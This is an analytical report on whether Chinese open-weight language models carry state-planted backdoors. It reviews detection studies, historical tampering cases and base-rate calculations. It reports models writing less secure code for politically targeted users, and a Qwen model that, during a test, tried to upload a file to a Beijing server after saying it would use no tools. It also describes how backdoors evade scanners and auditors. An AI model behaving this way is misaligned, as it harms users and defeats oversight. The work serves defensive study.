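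An activist who used that application could come to real harm whether or not anyone intended the insecure code, but the code counts as model tampering only if someone did. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and suggests that the code was an accidental side effect of political training. A model that has learned to treat "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" as something bad may behave badly when those words appear in a prompt, including by writing bad code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training changes a model's behaviour on tasks the training never covered.

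A still more mundane possibility is that R1's training pulled it towards both refusing and helping with these requests, and the conflict made its code worse. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution, the code was not valid in the language the researchers had asked for.

That example also counts against deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur would want the victim to install the program, and a program that doesn't run can't be used for spying. The refusals count against it too, because a Falun Gong group whose requests R1 refuses nearly half the time will probably use another model. A competent agency would have wanted R1 to help such groups while leaving one subtle weakness that the agency knew how to exploit.

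A modest rise in the rate of flaws is easier to deny than a fixed backdoor, but the agency would then have to find out which of the programs activists were already using had flaws, and what those flaws were.

DeepSeek also made a smaller model by training an existing one on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that the smaller model's bias was often stronger than R1's. The pattern can therefore spread through ordinary training data to models that nobody has altered directly, which fits either explanation. A better test would compare R1 with a copy retrained to remove the censorship. If the insecure code disappeared along with the refusals, it was probably a side effect of political training.

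CrowdStrike used two Western models as its main comparisons and named no other Chinese developer's model in its results. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite independent researchers who found less secure code in "some Chinese models". The committees may be citing the same study, so this shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

### The evidence for deliberate tampering

None of these tests found a deliberately planted backdoor. The official documents of late 2026 contain different accusations. In their advisory, NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese developers of copying American models. The House Homeland Security Committee warns in its fifth finding that Chinese models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

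These documents can't rule out that someone has confirmed a case. The House report has a classified annex, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees drew partly on classified briefings. The published tests were also poorly suited to finding a backdoor. CAISI measured how models respond to known kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike found its pattern because it guessed that political words might matter.

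An article on the legal website Just Security makes a stronger claim, predicting that no Chinese model would come close to meeting its proposed standards, which would test for backdoors, jailbreaks, hijacking and alignment with a foreign adversary. Published results support that prediction for DeepSeek's 2025 models on jailbreaks, hijacking and political content, but GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking counts against it. The article calls the presence of backdoors "measurable", but experiments with hidden loyalties have shown that an auditor can easily miss one.

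### State contact with the laboratories

Chinese officials can influence the people who build these models. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The technology publication The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. Employees in that position would find it hard to refuse a request, but the reported purpose of the restrictions was to keep knowledge in China.

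The state has also intervened in the ownership of AI companies. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that Beijing ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. The authorities were also investigating whether Manus and other relocated start-ups had broken export-control laws. Moving abroad therefore may not free a developer from Chinese pressure.

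Tan also cites a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that regulators had met large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and discussed whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open-weight. According to Reuters, officials also raised the possibility of scrutinising investors in AI start-ups more closely. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* also says Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions. In November, the House report still referred to restrictions that Beijing had "reportedly considered".

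Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing. Webster warns against treating this as a decision in favour of open weights. The phrase "open source and openness" dates back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed, and Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must have judged the risk acceptable.

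Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might come to consider open models too dangerous to release as their hacking and biology abilities approach those of the leading American systems.

In all these reports, officials wanted to control who could obtain Chinese AI, who could own it and where its makers could go. None describes a request to alter a model secretly. The July meetings are slight evidence against an existing sabotage programme, since a state with backdoors in its exported models would want foreigners to keep downloading them. The evidence is only slight because the regulators at those meetings might not have known what the MSS was doing.

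### Reasons for and against sabotaging exports

China has worked hard to get foreigners to use its models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) trace official support for open development from a 2015 internet strategy to a 2025 AI plan that called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". They find that the policies link openness to attracting developers, shaping technical standards and relying less on foreign technology. Webster adds commercial reasons for openness. Companies that build on Alibaba's Qwen models may buy its cloud services, and American chip controls leave Chinese start-ups without enough computing power to serve every customer themselves.

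The House committees interpret the same policy as a plan to make other countries dependent. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Sabotage would be risky on this interpretation too, because customers have to trust the models long enough to become dependent on them, and proof of a backdoor in one would drive customers away from the others. Beijing would also gain some leverage from dependence without a backdoor, because it could restrict access to later models or change their terms.

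China's armed forces use these models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees found a July tender for a military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Major American companies were using some of the same model families. If Baita's public weights contained a backdoor, a foreign agency that discovered the trigger might be able to use it against Chinese soldiers. The military could avoid this by getting clean copies, but more people would then know that the public weights contained a backdoor.

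The strongest motive for sabotage is how widely the models are used. Airbnb told investigators that a Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. A coding model would be an especially attractive target, because flaws in the software it writes can remain after the customer replaces the model.

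The committees accept that running the models on a customer's own servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A Chinese agency that wanted the data would then have to break in, bribe someone or rely on something hidden in the weights. Removing a model can take time. DoorDash said that replacing one it had built into a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

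The MSS might weigh all this differently from the ministries that promote exports. It would not bear most of the commercial cost of a scandal, and evidence that it delayed publishing serious software flaws suggests it will sometimes leave Chinese users exposed to help its hacking operations. A government preparing for war over Taiwan would also care less about Alibaba's cloud sales and more about disrupting American companies, but it could only use a backdoor that someone had already taken the risk of installing in peacetime.

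New export restrictions could make sabotage less risky. If the Chinese government told developers to keep their best models in the country and publish a separate version for foreigners, an agency could tamper with that version without endangering users in China.

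## Why the public record misses cases, and what to count

Nobody has publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model. How much that should reassure the Ohio hospital depends on the detection probability, the chance that the public would know about a case by now if it had happened. If that chance is 90 percent, the absence of confirmed cases is strong evidence that there have been few, if any. If it is 5 percent, there would more likely than not be no confirmed cases even if ten had happened.

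### From a secret demand to a public case

A case of compelled tampering enters the public record only after an official makes the demand, someone notices it or its effects, someone discloses it, and an outsider confirms the account. At each step, the record can miss real cases or include doubtful ones.

Officials can make a demand without leaving a document, as in the Zoom case, and a company that guesses what they want may never receive a demand. Observers can also overcount by assuming that any company serving the state is obeying an order. Counting paid work as compulsion, for example, would add dozens of cases from the leaked i-Soon files.

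People are much more likely to notice a demand for data than a backdoor. Shi Tao learned of Yahoo's role because the judges who convicted him cited its records. A hospital whose model occasionally gives a bad answer has no particular reason to suspect sabotage, and if an agency were saving a backdoor for a war, it would have no noticeable effects until then. But people who look hard for sabotage will find ordinary flaws that resemble it, such as Huawei's badly written code.

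Even people who know about a case have reasons to keep quiet. The National Intelligence Law punishes employees who leak what they learn about intelligence work. A customer may not want to disclose a breach, and a foreign intelligence service that finds a backdoor may want to protect its source or use the backdoor itself. But politicians who want to restrict Chinese technology, and companies that compete with it, have reasons to publicise even weak evidence. Their claims may still be true, but a weak accusation against a Chinese developer will probably get more attention than an equally weak one against a Canadian developer.

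Confirmation is difficult because no independent Chinese court reviews the MSS's demands in public, and foreign governments classify much of their evidence. The examples of censorship abroad in the American declaration on TikTok are blacked out. An analyst has to leave such claims out of a count of proved cases, even though some may be true. Repetition can lead to overcounting, because three reports that rely on one source can look like three cases. Confusing hacking with compulsion also leads to overcounting, because the break-ins at NetSarang and Piriform would then be treated as evidence that companies obey orders.

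These errors don't cancel out, because over-counting mostly inflates broad claims that China uses its technology companies, while under-counting is probably worst for secret changes to products. If half of all cases got through each of the last three steps, one in eight would become public. For a dormant backdoor, the chance at each step could be much lower than half. It would also be lower for a model released last month than for one researchers have studied for three years.

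### Crypto AG and Dual_EC

The best-documented example of how long tampering can stay hidden comes from Western intelligence agencies. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly became its joint owners in June 1970, and the CIA became sole owner in 1994. Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* reports that the company sold both secure machines and weakened ones whose codes the two agencies could break. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon* reports that more than sixty countries bought its devices and that intermediaries hid the ownership even from the company's employees.

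One of those employees was Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months. A book about his case aired suspicions about the company, as did television programmes in Switzerland and Austria, but he died in July 2018 without learning the full story, according to Crypto Museum's *The Hans Bühler Affair*. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993 and later benefited from it. Journalists published details from a classified CIA history in February 2020. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) notes that specialists had long known about the rigged machines and that only the documents were new.

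An analyst who counted only proven cases would therefore have missed Crypto AG for almost fifty years. The case shows that a state can tamper with a company's products for decades without most of the company's staff knowing, and that another country's intelligence service may find out and say nothing. The agencies did this by buying the company, so the case is not an example of compulsion.

Crypto AG is a poor guide to how often China, or any state, tampers with products. It is famous because it was exceptionally successful. Operations that investigators exposed within a year are less memorable, and those still secret may have lasted longer. Crypto AG's customers were also governments that used closed machines and had little reason to share what they learned about them, whereas thousands of researchers can download the same open-weight model and publish what they find.

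The Dual_EC case better shows what public inspection can achieve. Dual_EC generates the random numbers that encryption software turns into secret keys. NIST, the American standards agency, approved it in June 2006. The standard includes two fixed values, P and Q. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page by cryptographers, explains that whoever chose one of these values could have derived it from a secret number. With that number and 32 bytes of output, they could calculate everything the generator would produce next, including other people's keys.

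Project Bullrun also uses patent filings to show that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, knew of this possibility by 2005. The researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson warned about it publicly at a conference in 2007. Experts had other reasons for suspicion. *Dual EC*, by Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, describes the method as much slower than the alternatives and its output as less random. NIST still did not withdraw the method until April 2014, after the press reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

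Everyone could read the standard, and experts warned about the weakness within about a year. But the text could not show whether anyone had kept the secret number, and nobody has published it, so the backdoor is still strongly suspected rather than proved. With open weights, researchers could likewise find something odd in a model and argue for years about whether it was deliberate. Their task would be harder than the cryptographers' because they would have to interpret billions of numbers instead of two.

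Dual_EC also shows that a weakness introduced by one party can be exploited by another. In 2015 the American company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders, apparently in 2012, had replaced the fixed value in Juniper's version of Dual_EC, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic.

### Partial disclosure in the United States and Britain

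Some governments publish figures on their demands. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) is the thirteenth in a yearly series on American national security surveillance. Section 702 lets the government make American companies help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The government had 349,823 targets under this law in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. It also obtained three court orders for business records that year. They produced 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, so the number of orders is a poor measure of how many people they affect.

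China appears to publish nothing similar. Judging by the American figures, even a large state with legal limits on its surveillance makes data demands on an enormous scale, so it would be unsurprising if China did too. But ODNI counts surveillance and requests for records, not changes to products. If the CIA secretly bought another encryption company, the published totals need not change. The Ohio hospital would therefore learn almost nothing about backdoors from a Chinese version of the report.

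Britain's recent dispute with Apple does concern a product. A technical capability notice is a secret order that compels a company to change its services so that the government can use its investigatory powers (Liberty, 2026). On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the home secretary had served one on Apple in January, demanding access to users' encrypted data. Apple soon withdrew its strongest encryption for British customers. If a notice was the reason, the company could not legally say so, according to The Record.

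Apple challenged the home secretary's powers before a special court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The government asked the tribunal to keep the existence of the case and the names of the parties secret, and then asked it not to list the hearing publicly. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the judges refused both requests and called an entirely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step". Neither side has confirmed that the notice exists. According to Computer Weekly, the judges decided to proceed on "assumed facts" so that lawyers could argue in open court without anyone admitting that there was a notice.

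Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that in October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the government had replaced the first notice with one aimed at British users. It adds that the tribunal dismissed Apple's case because circumstances had changed, and that Apple filed a new case in August 2026.

The press learned of this order within weeks, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Apple is rich and has its headquarters in another country, the *Post*'s sources included a former White House adviser, and a court was willing to overrule the government on secrecy. An AI developer in Hangzhou that received a similar order from the MSS would have none of these advantages. The case therefore weakens the argument that China can't be issuing such orders because nobody has seen one. It doesn't show whether China does issue them, or how many other British notices remain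 secret. Britain also reportedly demanded access to data that Apple stores, which is closer to the decryption duty in China's Counterterrorism Law than to a hidden behaviour in a model's weights.

### How well tests find hidden behaviour

Anyone can examine an open-weight model, so a backdoor could become public even if no insider disclosed it. In 2024 Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study showed that a model could be trained to misbehave only when its input contained a trigger, and that ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later that year researchers developed a simple check of a model's internal activity that could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the check scored over 99 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 50. But the check examines one input at a time, so it would not reveal the backdoor to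 an auditor who never entered the trigger.

Newer methods try to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on a model's tendency to memorise the training examples that taught it the backdoor. Testers can get the model to repeat fragments of those examples by entering only the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation. The scanner then checks whether any fragment acts as a trigger, for instance by making the model's answers uniform. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's detection rates.

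*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) mainly presents a way to plant backdoors, but it also tests two defences against them: an AI auditor that inspects the model's files and a statistical detector trained on examples of the same attack.

Other testers only converse with the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope of finding the trigger by chance. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. They then had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and counted the investigation a success if any guess was right.

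| Method | Altered models | Clean models | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Caught 36 of 41 | Flagged 0 of 13 | The weights, and a backdoor with a fixed response |
| Detector in *Lazare, veni foras* | Caught 91% | Flagged 10% | Examples of the same attack |
| AI auditor in *Lazare, veni foras* | Passed 47 of 114 as clean | Cleared 96 of 103 | The weights |
| Khilar's comparison of weights, after a correction | Caught all in one test run | Flagged 0 of 6 | An earlier version that the auditor trusts |
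| Feeding answers back | Found a trigger in 2.2% of attempts | 2 false triggers in 1,185 attempts | Only conversation |
| AuditBench agent | Right in 58% of runs with the best tool, 36% with ordinary chat | Not part of this score | Ten guesses |

Most of these results come from backdoors that the researchers had planted in fairly small models. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The samples are also small. If the scanner wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models, it would still pass 13 clean models in a row about one time in twenty.

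The methods also fail in predictable circumstances. Microsoft's scanner works less well when a trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code, than when it produces a set phrase, and a saboteur trying to weaken customers' software would want varied output. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the examples, so a scanner that relies on memorisation might miss it.

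Their own method trains a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two still differ. This revealed several planted backdoors and the political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The second model can come from a different family, so the hospital could try comparing Baita's model with an American one. But the method only ranks suspicious topics for a person to investigate, and doesn't give a verdict with a known rate of false alarms.

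A detector may also be tuned to one set of models and fail on others. Khilar found that an uncorrected version of the weight comparison flagged two of six clean models, because their makers had trained them more slowly than the models used to set the threshold. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a more serious failure in a programme run by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. Four detectors had perfect scores on one set of language models, but on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, their results varied widely and the worst were about as good as guessing. This weakness matters because an attacker with millions of potential victims might accept an unreliable trigger.

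In AuditBench, the hardest models to investigate were trained on example conversations to show a behaviour, then penalised in training for admitting it. The investigating agent succeeded in 22 percent of runs with these models, averaged across its tools. A state that wanted to hide a behaviour could use similar training.

False alarms matter because backdoors are probably rare. If one release in a thousand contained a backdoor and a detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean models, screening a thousand releases would produce about a hundred false alarms and at most one correct detection. Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can pick up "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts from their training data that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. A working trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

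Testing makes tampering more likely to be detected in an open-weight model than in a closed product. Someone who runs the right scanner has a reasonable chance of finding a crude backdoor that makes a popular model produce a fixed phrase. The chance is probably much lower for a subtle bias in code if the model is very large and its developer knows the published tests. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that a comprehensive audit of a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so few people will attempt one.

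### The quantity to estimate

The hospital needs the probability that an open-weight model from a Chinese developer has been tampered with before the developer publishes it. The estimate should include tampering under a government order, by a bribed engineer or by an intruder, because each would do the hospital the same harm. It should exclude openly required censorship, accidental flaws and changes that someone else makes to a copy after release.

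A legislator asking about China's compelled-assistance laws needs the probability that the state forced the developer to tamper with the model. That probability can't exceed the hospital's number and may be far below it, since an agency has other ways to get access to the weights.

### Four reference classes

Estimating either number starts with a base rate, which requires a reference class of comparable cases. The choice can change the answer enormously.

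| Reference class | Event | Unit | Period | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All demands on Chinese firms | The state makes a demand the firm cannot safely refuse | One demand | 2002–2026 | Dominated by data and censorship |
| Altered Chinese products | Someone secretly adds a harmful feature | One product in one year | 2012–2026 | Unclear who was responsible; no agreed total of products |
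| State tampering by any country | A state secretly weakens a product or standard | One operation | 1970–2026 | Includes only exposed operations, and no count of products left alone |
| Chinese open-weight releases | The published weights contain model tampering | One model family | 2023–2026 | Short period and weak tests |

Demands on Chinese firms help analysts estimate whether Baita would comply with an order, but a rate based mostly on requests for chat records would greatly overstate the risk of a backdoor. An analyst who wants to use cases from foreign companies with staff in China, such as Zoom, should also include such companies in the reference class.

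Cases of altered products are closer to model tampering because they involve concealment and harm to customers, but it is hard to choose a denominator for them. An analyst could divide the same few cases by every software product China exports or only by those that would attract a spy, and the first rate might be a thousand times lower.

The record of tampering by any country is the longest, so more of the secret cases have had time to come out. It shows that capable states sometimes sabotage commercial technology, which is a good reason not to estimate the risk as zero. We can't calculate a rate from it, because nobody has a list of the products that the CIA or the MSS considered tampering with but left alone.

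Chinese open-weight releases are the best starting point because they match the event the hospital cares about and an analyst can count them. There are no publicly confirmed cases among them. But the period is short and the tests can miss a great deal, so the older cases still help us judge how much weight to give that absence.

### Why releases are not independent

Suppose Baita trained four large models, derived sixteen smaller ones from them, and published all twenty. Researchers have found no backdoor in any of them, but these are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. If an engineer tampered with one of the large models, the smaller ones derived from it might inherit the behaviour, much as a smaller DeepSeek model picked up R1's bias against politically sensitive groups.

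Even the four large models have a lot in common, because the same people trained them on overlapping data, under pressure from the same officials. An MSS officer could reach all four by recruiting the head of training, but could reach none without contacting the company. Baita's record may therefore count as little more than a single observation about whether the state has a secret arrangement with Baita. Treating it as twenty observations would greatly overstate the evidence.

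The tests are not independent either. If a scanner can't find a certain kind of backdoor, it will miss that kind in all twenty models, so the twentieth clean result adds very little to the first.

Different companies' models can also derive from the same original. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution in several countries. This makes it easier for one actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who was responsible. A hundred adapted copies of a Qwen model on a public website are mostly evidence about Alibaba's original, though each copy is also another opportunity for someone else to tamper. An analyst should therefore count original model families, group them by developer, and separately count copies that others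 have altered.

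## Calculating a base rate for model tampering

The Ohio hospital has two ways to estimate the chance that someone tampered with Baita's model. It can start from the public record, which contains no confirmed case, and work out how common tampering could be without anyone having exposed it. Or it can break tampering into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply them. The inputs to both calculations are illustrative because nobody has measured them, but the calculations can still help the hospital find out which inputs matter.

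### How common tampering could be with no known cases

Suppose that a fraction p of releases contain tampering, and that the tampering in each of these has a probability d of having become public by now. A release picked at random then has a probability pd of being a known case. If n releases are independent, the probability that none of them is a known case is (1 − pd)^n.

The higher p is, the harder it is to explain an empty record. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would produce an empty record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they don't reject is the 95 percent upper bound, which comes from solving this equation:

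(1 − pd)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − pd) ≈ −3. When pd is small, ln(1 − pd) is close to −pd, so p is roughly 3/(nd).

If detection is certain (d = 1), the bound is 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a side effect never appears in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients has a seizure, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says its origin is unknown and traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

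The version with d comes from disease surveys, whose tests miss some infections. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a general formula for a test that can miss infections and raise false alarms. If the test never raises false alarms and the survey finds no positives, the formula reduces to (1 − pd)^n.

| Independent units | d | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 200 releases | 1 | 1.5% |
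| 200 releases | 0.1 | 15% |
| 200 releases | 0.01 | None |
| 15 firms | 1 | 18% |
| 15 firms | 0.5 | 36% |
| 15 firms | 0.1 | None |

The third row has no bound because the record doesn't rule out even the worst case, in which someone tampered with all 200 releases. If each case of tampering had a 1 percent chance of becoming public, there would still be a 13 percent chance of no known cases.

In the rows for firms, p is the chance that a firm has released at least one tampered model, and d is the chance that the public would know if it had. These rows suit an analyst who thinks that tampering in all of a firm's releases depends on whether the firm has a secret arrangement with the state. Even with perfect detection, finding no tampering at 15 firms doesn't rule out that one in six firms has such an arrangement.

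Counting copies leads to the opposite mistake. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), a news article about a disputed test of one Qwen model, mentions a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. If each were an independent release with d = 1, the upper bound would be about 1 in 38,000. That bound would be far too low, because the copies aren't independent and nobody has studied most of them. Deciding which releases to count is also difficult. Townsend's *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (2026) reports research by Cisco, an American technology company, which found that country-of-origin labels can obscure what a model inherited from earlier ones.

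Researchers also study some releases far more closely than others. When d varies, the sum of the individual detection probabilities replaces nd. If 20 famous models each have a d of 0.5 and 180 obscure ones each have 0.02, the sum is 13.6 and the upper bound is about 21 percent. The obscure models are nine-tenths of the releases but contribute only about a quarter of the sum.

Experiments with planted backdoors could support almost any value of d. Khilar's detector flagged every backdoor in its tests, and its scores did not fall when the attacker camouflaged the backdoors. But ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* describes a contest whose organisers hid a backdoor in one of seven small models and offered $51,200 to anyone who found it. Every open-source scanner the organisers tried classified the altered model as clean, and several ranked a clean model as more suspicious.

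Contest organisers have an incentive to pick a backdoor that scanners miss, but a spy has the same incentive. Zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes a similar puzzle with three full-size DeepSeek-V3 models. Contestants had the complete weights, but trying a wide range of prompts did not quite work. All these experiments measure whether a test would catch a backdoor, which is only one of the factors in d.

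The 95 percent confidence level is also a choice, since the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* works at any level. At 80 percent, the bound for 200 releases with d = 0.1 falls from 15 percent to 8 percent, even though the evidence about the models is the same.

None of these bounds estimates how often tampering happens, and the true rate could be zero in every row of the table. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns of a similar problem in medicine, where the rule of three can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. Reporting that "up to 15 percent of Chinese models may contain backdoors" would misuse the second row.

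### Two disputed cases from October 2026

The count of zero depends on how analysts classify ambiguous behaviour. In August, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) relayed a report by Viola Zhou of Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. Two claims in October challenged that statement.

The first came from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, whose *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a security test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. During the test, the model tried to upload a file to a storage server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model first listed the files in a temporary folder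 and checked which transfer tools the machine had. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection.

Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought this was probably a habit left over from training. Bot Mutiny reports that one initial sceptic went through Cohere's records and found strong evidence that the model invents suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. A training habit seems the better explanation. Alibaba's engineers probably train models on Alibaba's own cloud, so a model that had practised uploading files might well try a server there. The file contained only a short test string, and a competent spy would have taken something valuable and sent it to an address with no obvious link to Alibaba.

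Cohere's follow-up tests are harder to interpret. Testers typed the start of a network command and let the model finish it. When they added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of answers containing a web address rose from 4 percent to 92 percent. Critics argued that this steered the model towards the behaviour Cohere was looking for. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such steering. Cohere sells competing models to governments, so it benefits if they distrust free Chinese ones.

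The second claim concerned Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that the model's code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor. If a fifth of its programs were otherwise vulnerable, that would mean about four more per hundred. The pattern resembles CrowdStrike's result for DeepSeek-R1, but a defence contractor is a more obvious target for spies than a Tibetan bank. The gap could still be an accidental effect of training, as CrowdStrike suggested for R1.

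Neither case is a confirmed example of model tampering, and both should stay out of the count unless better evidence appears. Including one case in 200 releases would raise the upper bound from 1.5 to 2.35 percent if d = 1, and from 15 to 23.5 percent if d = 0.1. The choice of d therefore affects the bound much more than the classification of one case does. The case would matter far more as evidence that tampering happens at all.

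Cohere's result also illustrates how testers can miss a rare behaviour. The behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. A hospital that tested the model with 10,000 calls would have at most about a 10 percent chance of seeing it once or more. At a rate of one in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance. But Cohere calculates that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could see up to 100 such calls in that time.

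### What a clean audit adds

Baita could reassure the hospital by letting an outside laboratory audit its model. For this calculation, p is the hospital's estimate before the audit and d is the chance that the audit would catch tampering if it were there. If the audit never raises false alarms, the estimate after a clean result is:

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

For example, if p is 5 percent, then out of a thousand models, 50 contain tampering and 950 are clean. An audit with d = 0.1 catches 5 of the 50 and passes the other 995 models, of which 45 contain tampering, so a model that passes still has a 4.5 percent chance of containing tampering. An audit with d = 0.9 catches 45 and passes 955, of which 5 contain tampering, so the chance falls to 0.5 percent.

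The weak audit barely changes the estimate because a tampered model would pass it nearly as often as a clean one. A clean result multiplies the odds of tampering by 1 − d, and a factor of 0.9 lowers those odds far less than a factor of 0.1.

Baita might offer to repeat the weak audit. Five independent audits with d = 0.1 would together reduce the estimate from 5 percent to about 3 percent. Five audits with the same scanner would not be independent, so they would reduce it by less.

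False alarms make a pass even less reassuring. If an audit flags 10 percent of tampered models and also 10 percent of clean ones, a pass leaves the estimate unchanged at 5 percent. The hospital needs both rates from the auditor to interpret a pass for Baita's model.

### The steps to compelled tampering

The audit formula needs a starting estimate, and the upper bounds don't provide one. An analyst can build one by asking what would have to happen for the state to force Baita to tamper with its model. An agency would have to want this particular model altered. It would have to compel Baita instead of hacking it, bribing someone or giving up. Baita would have to comply, and the change would have to work and still be in the weights when the public downloaded them.

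Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The third is therefore the chance that Baita would comply once an agency had decided to ask, which may be higher than the chance that a typical company would agree to a typical request.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency wants this model altered | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| It goes through the developer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
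| The developer complies | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| The change works and survives release | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.0006% | 0.18% | 9.1% |

With the central figures, the state would have compelled tampering in about one model in 550. The low and high products differ by a factor of about 15,000, even though none of the inputs is outlandish. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so most combinations fall well inside that range.

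The first step is the most uncertain. Raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.2, with the other steps held fixed, raises the product from 0.009 percent to 1.8 percent, a factor of 200. Raising the probability of compliance alone from 0.3 to 0.95 raises the product by a factor of about three. Arguments about what the state would gain or lose by sabotaging its own exports concern the first step, so they deserve more attention than they usually get in debates about Chinese law.

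### The most the law can add

An analyst persuaded by a lawyer that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law leaves Baita no choice might raise the compliance figure from 0.6 to 0.95. The central product would then rise from 0.18 to 0.285 percent, or about one more tampered model in every thousand.

Let c be the chance that Baita would comply if the statute did not exist. At most, the statute can make compliance certain, raising the probability of this step from c to 1. If the other factors stay the same, the statute can multiply the product by at most 1/c. This limit is about 1.7 when c is 0.6, about 1.1 when c is 0.9, and 10 when c is 0.1.

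By securing compliance, the statute could make compelled tampering several times more likely only if most companies would refuse without it. But many critics who rely heavily on the statute also think that a Chinese company couldn't refuse the security services anyway, which implies that c is already high and the statute adds little.

The best reply is that the other factors might also change. An agency that expects Baita to obey may be more willing to ask. If the law doubled the first factor to 0.04 and also raised compliance to 0.95, the product would be 0.57 percent, which is more than three times the original and well above the 1.7-fold limit. The law could also lead an agency to approach the developer instead of hiring hackers.

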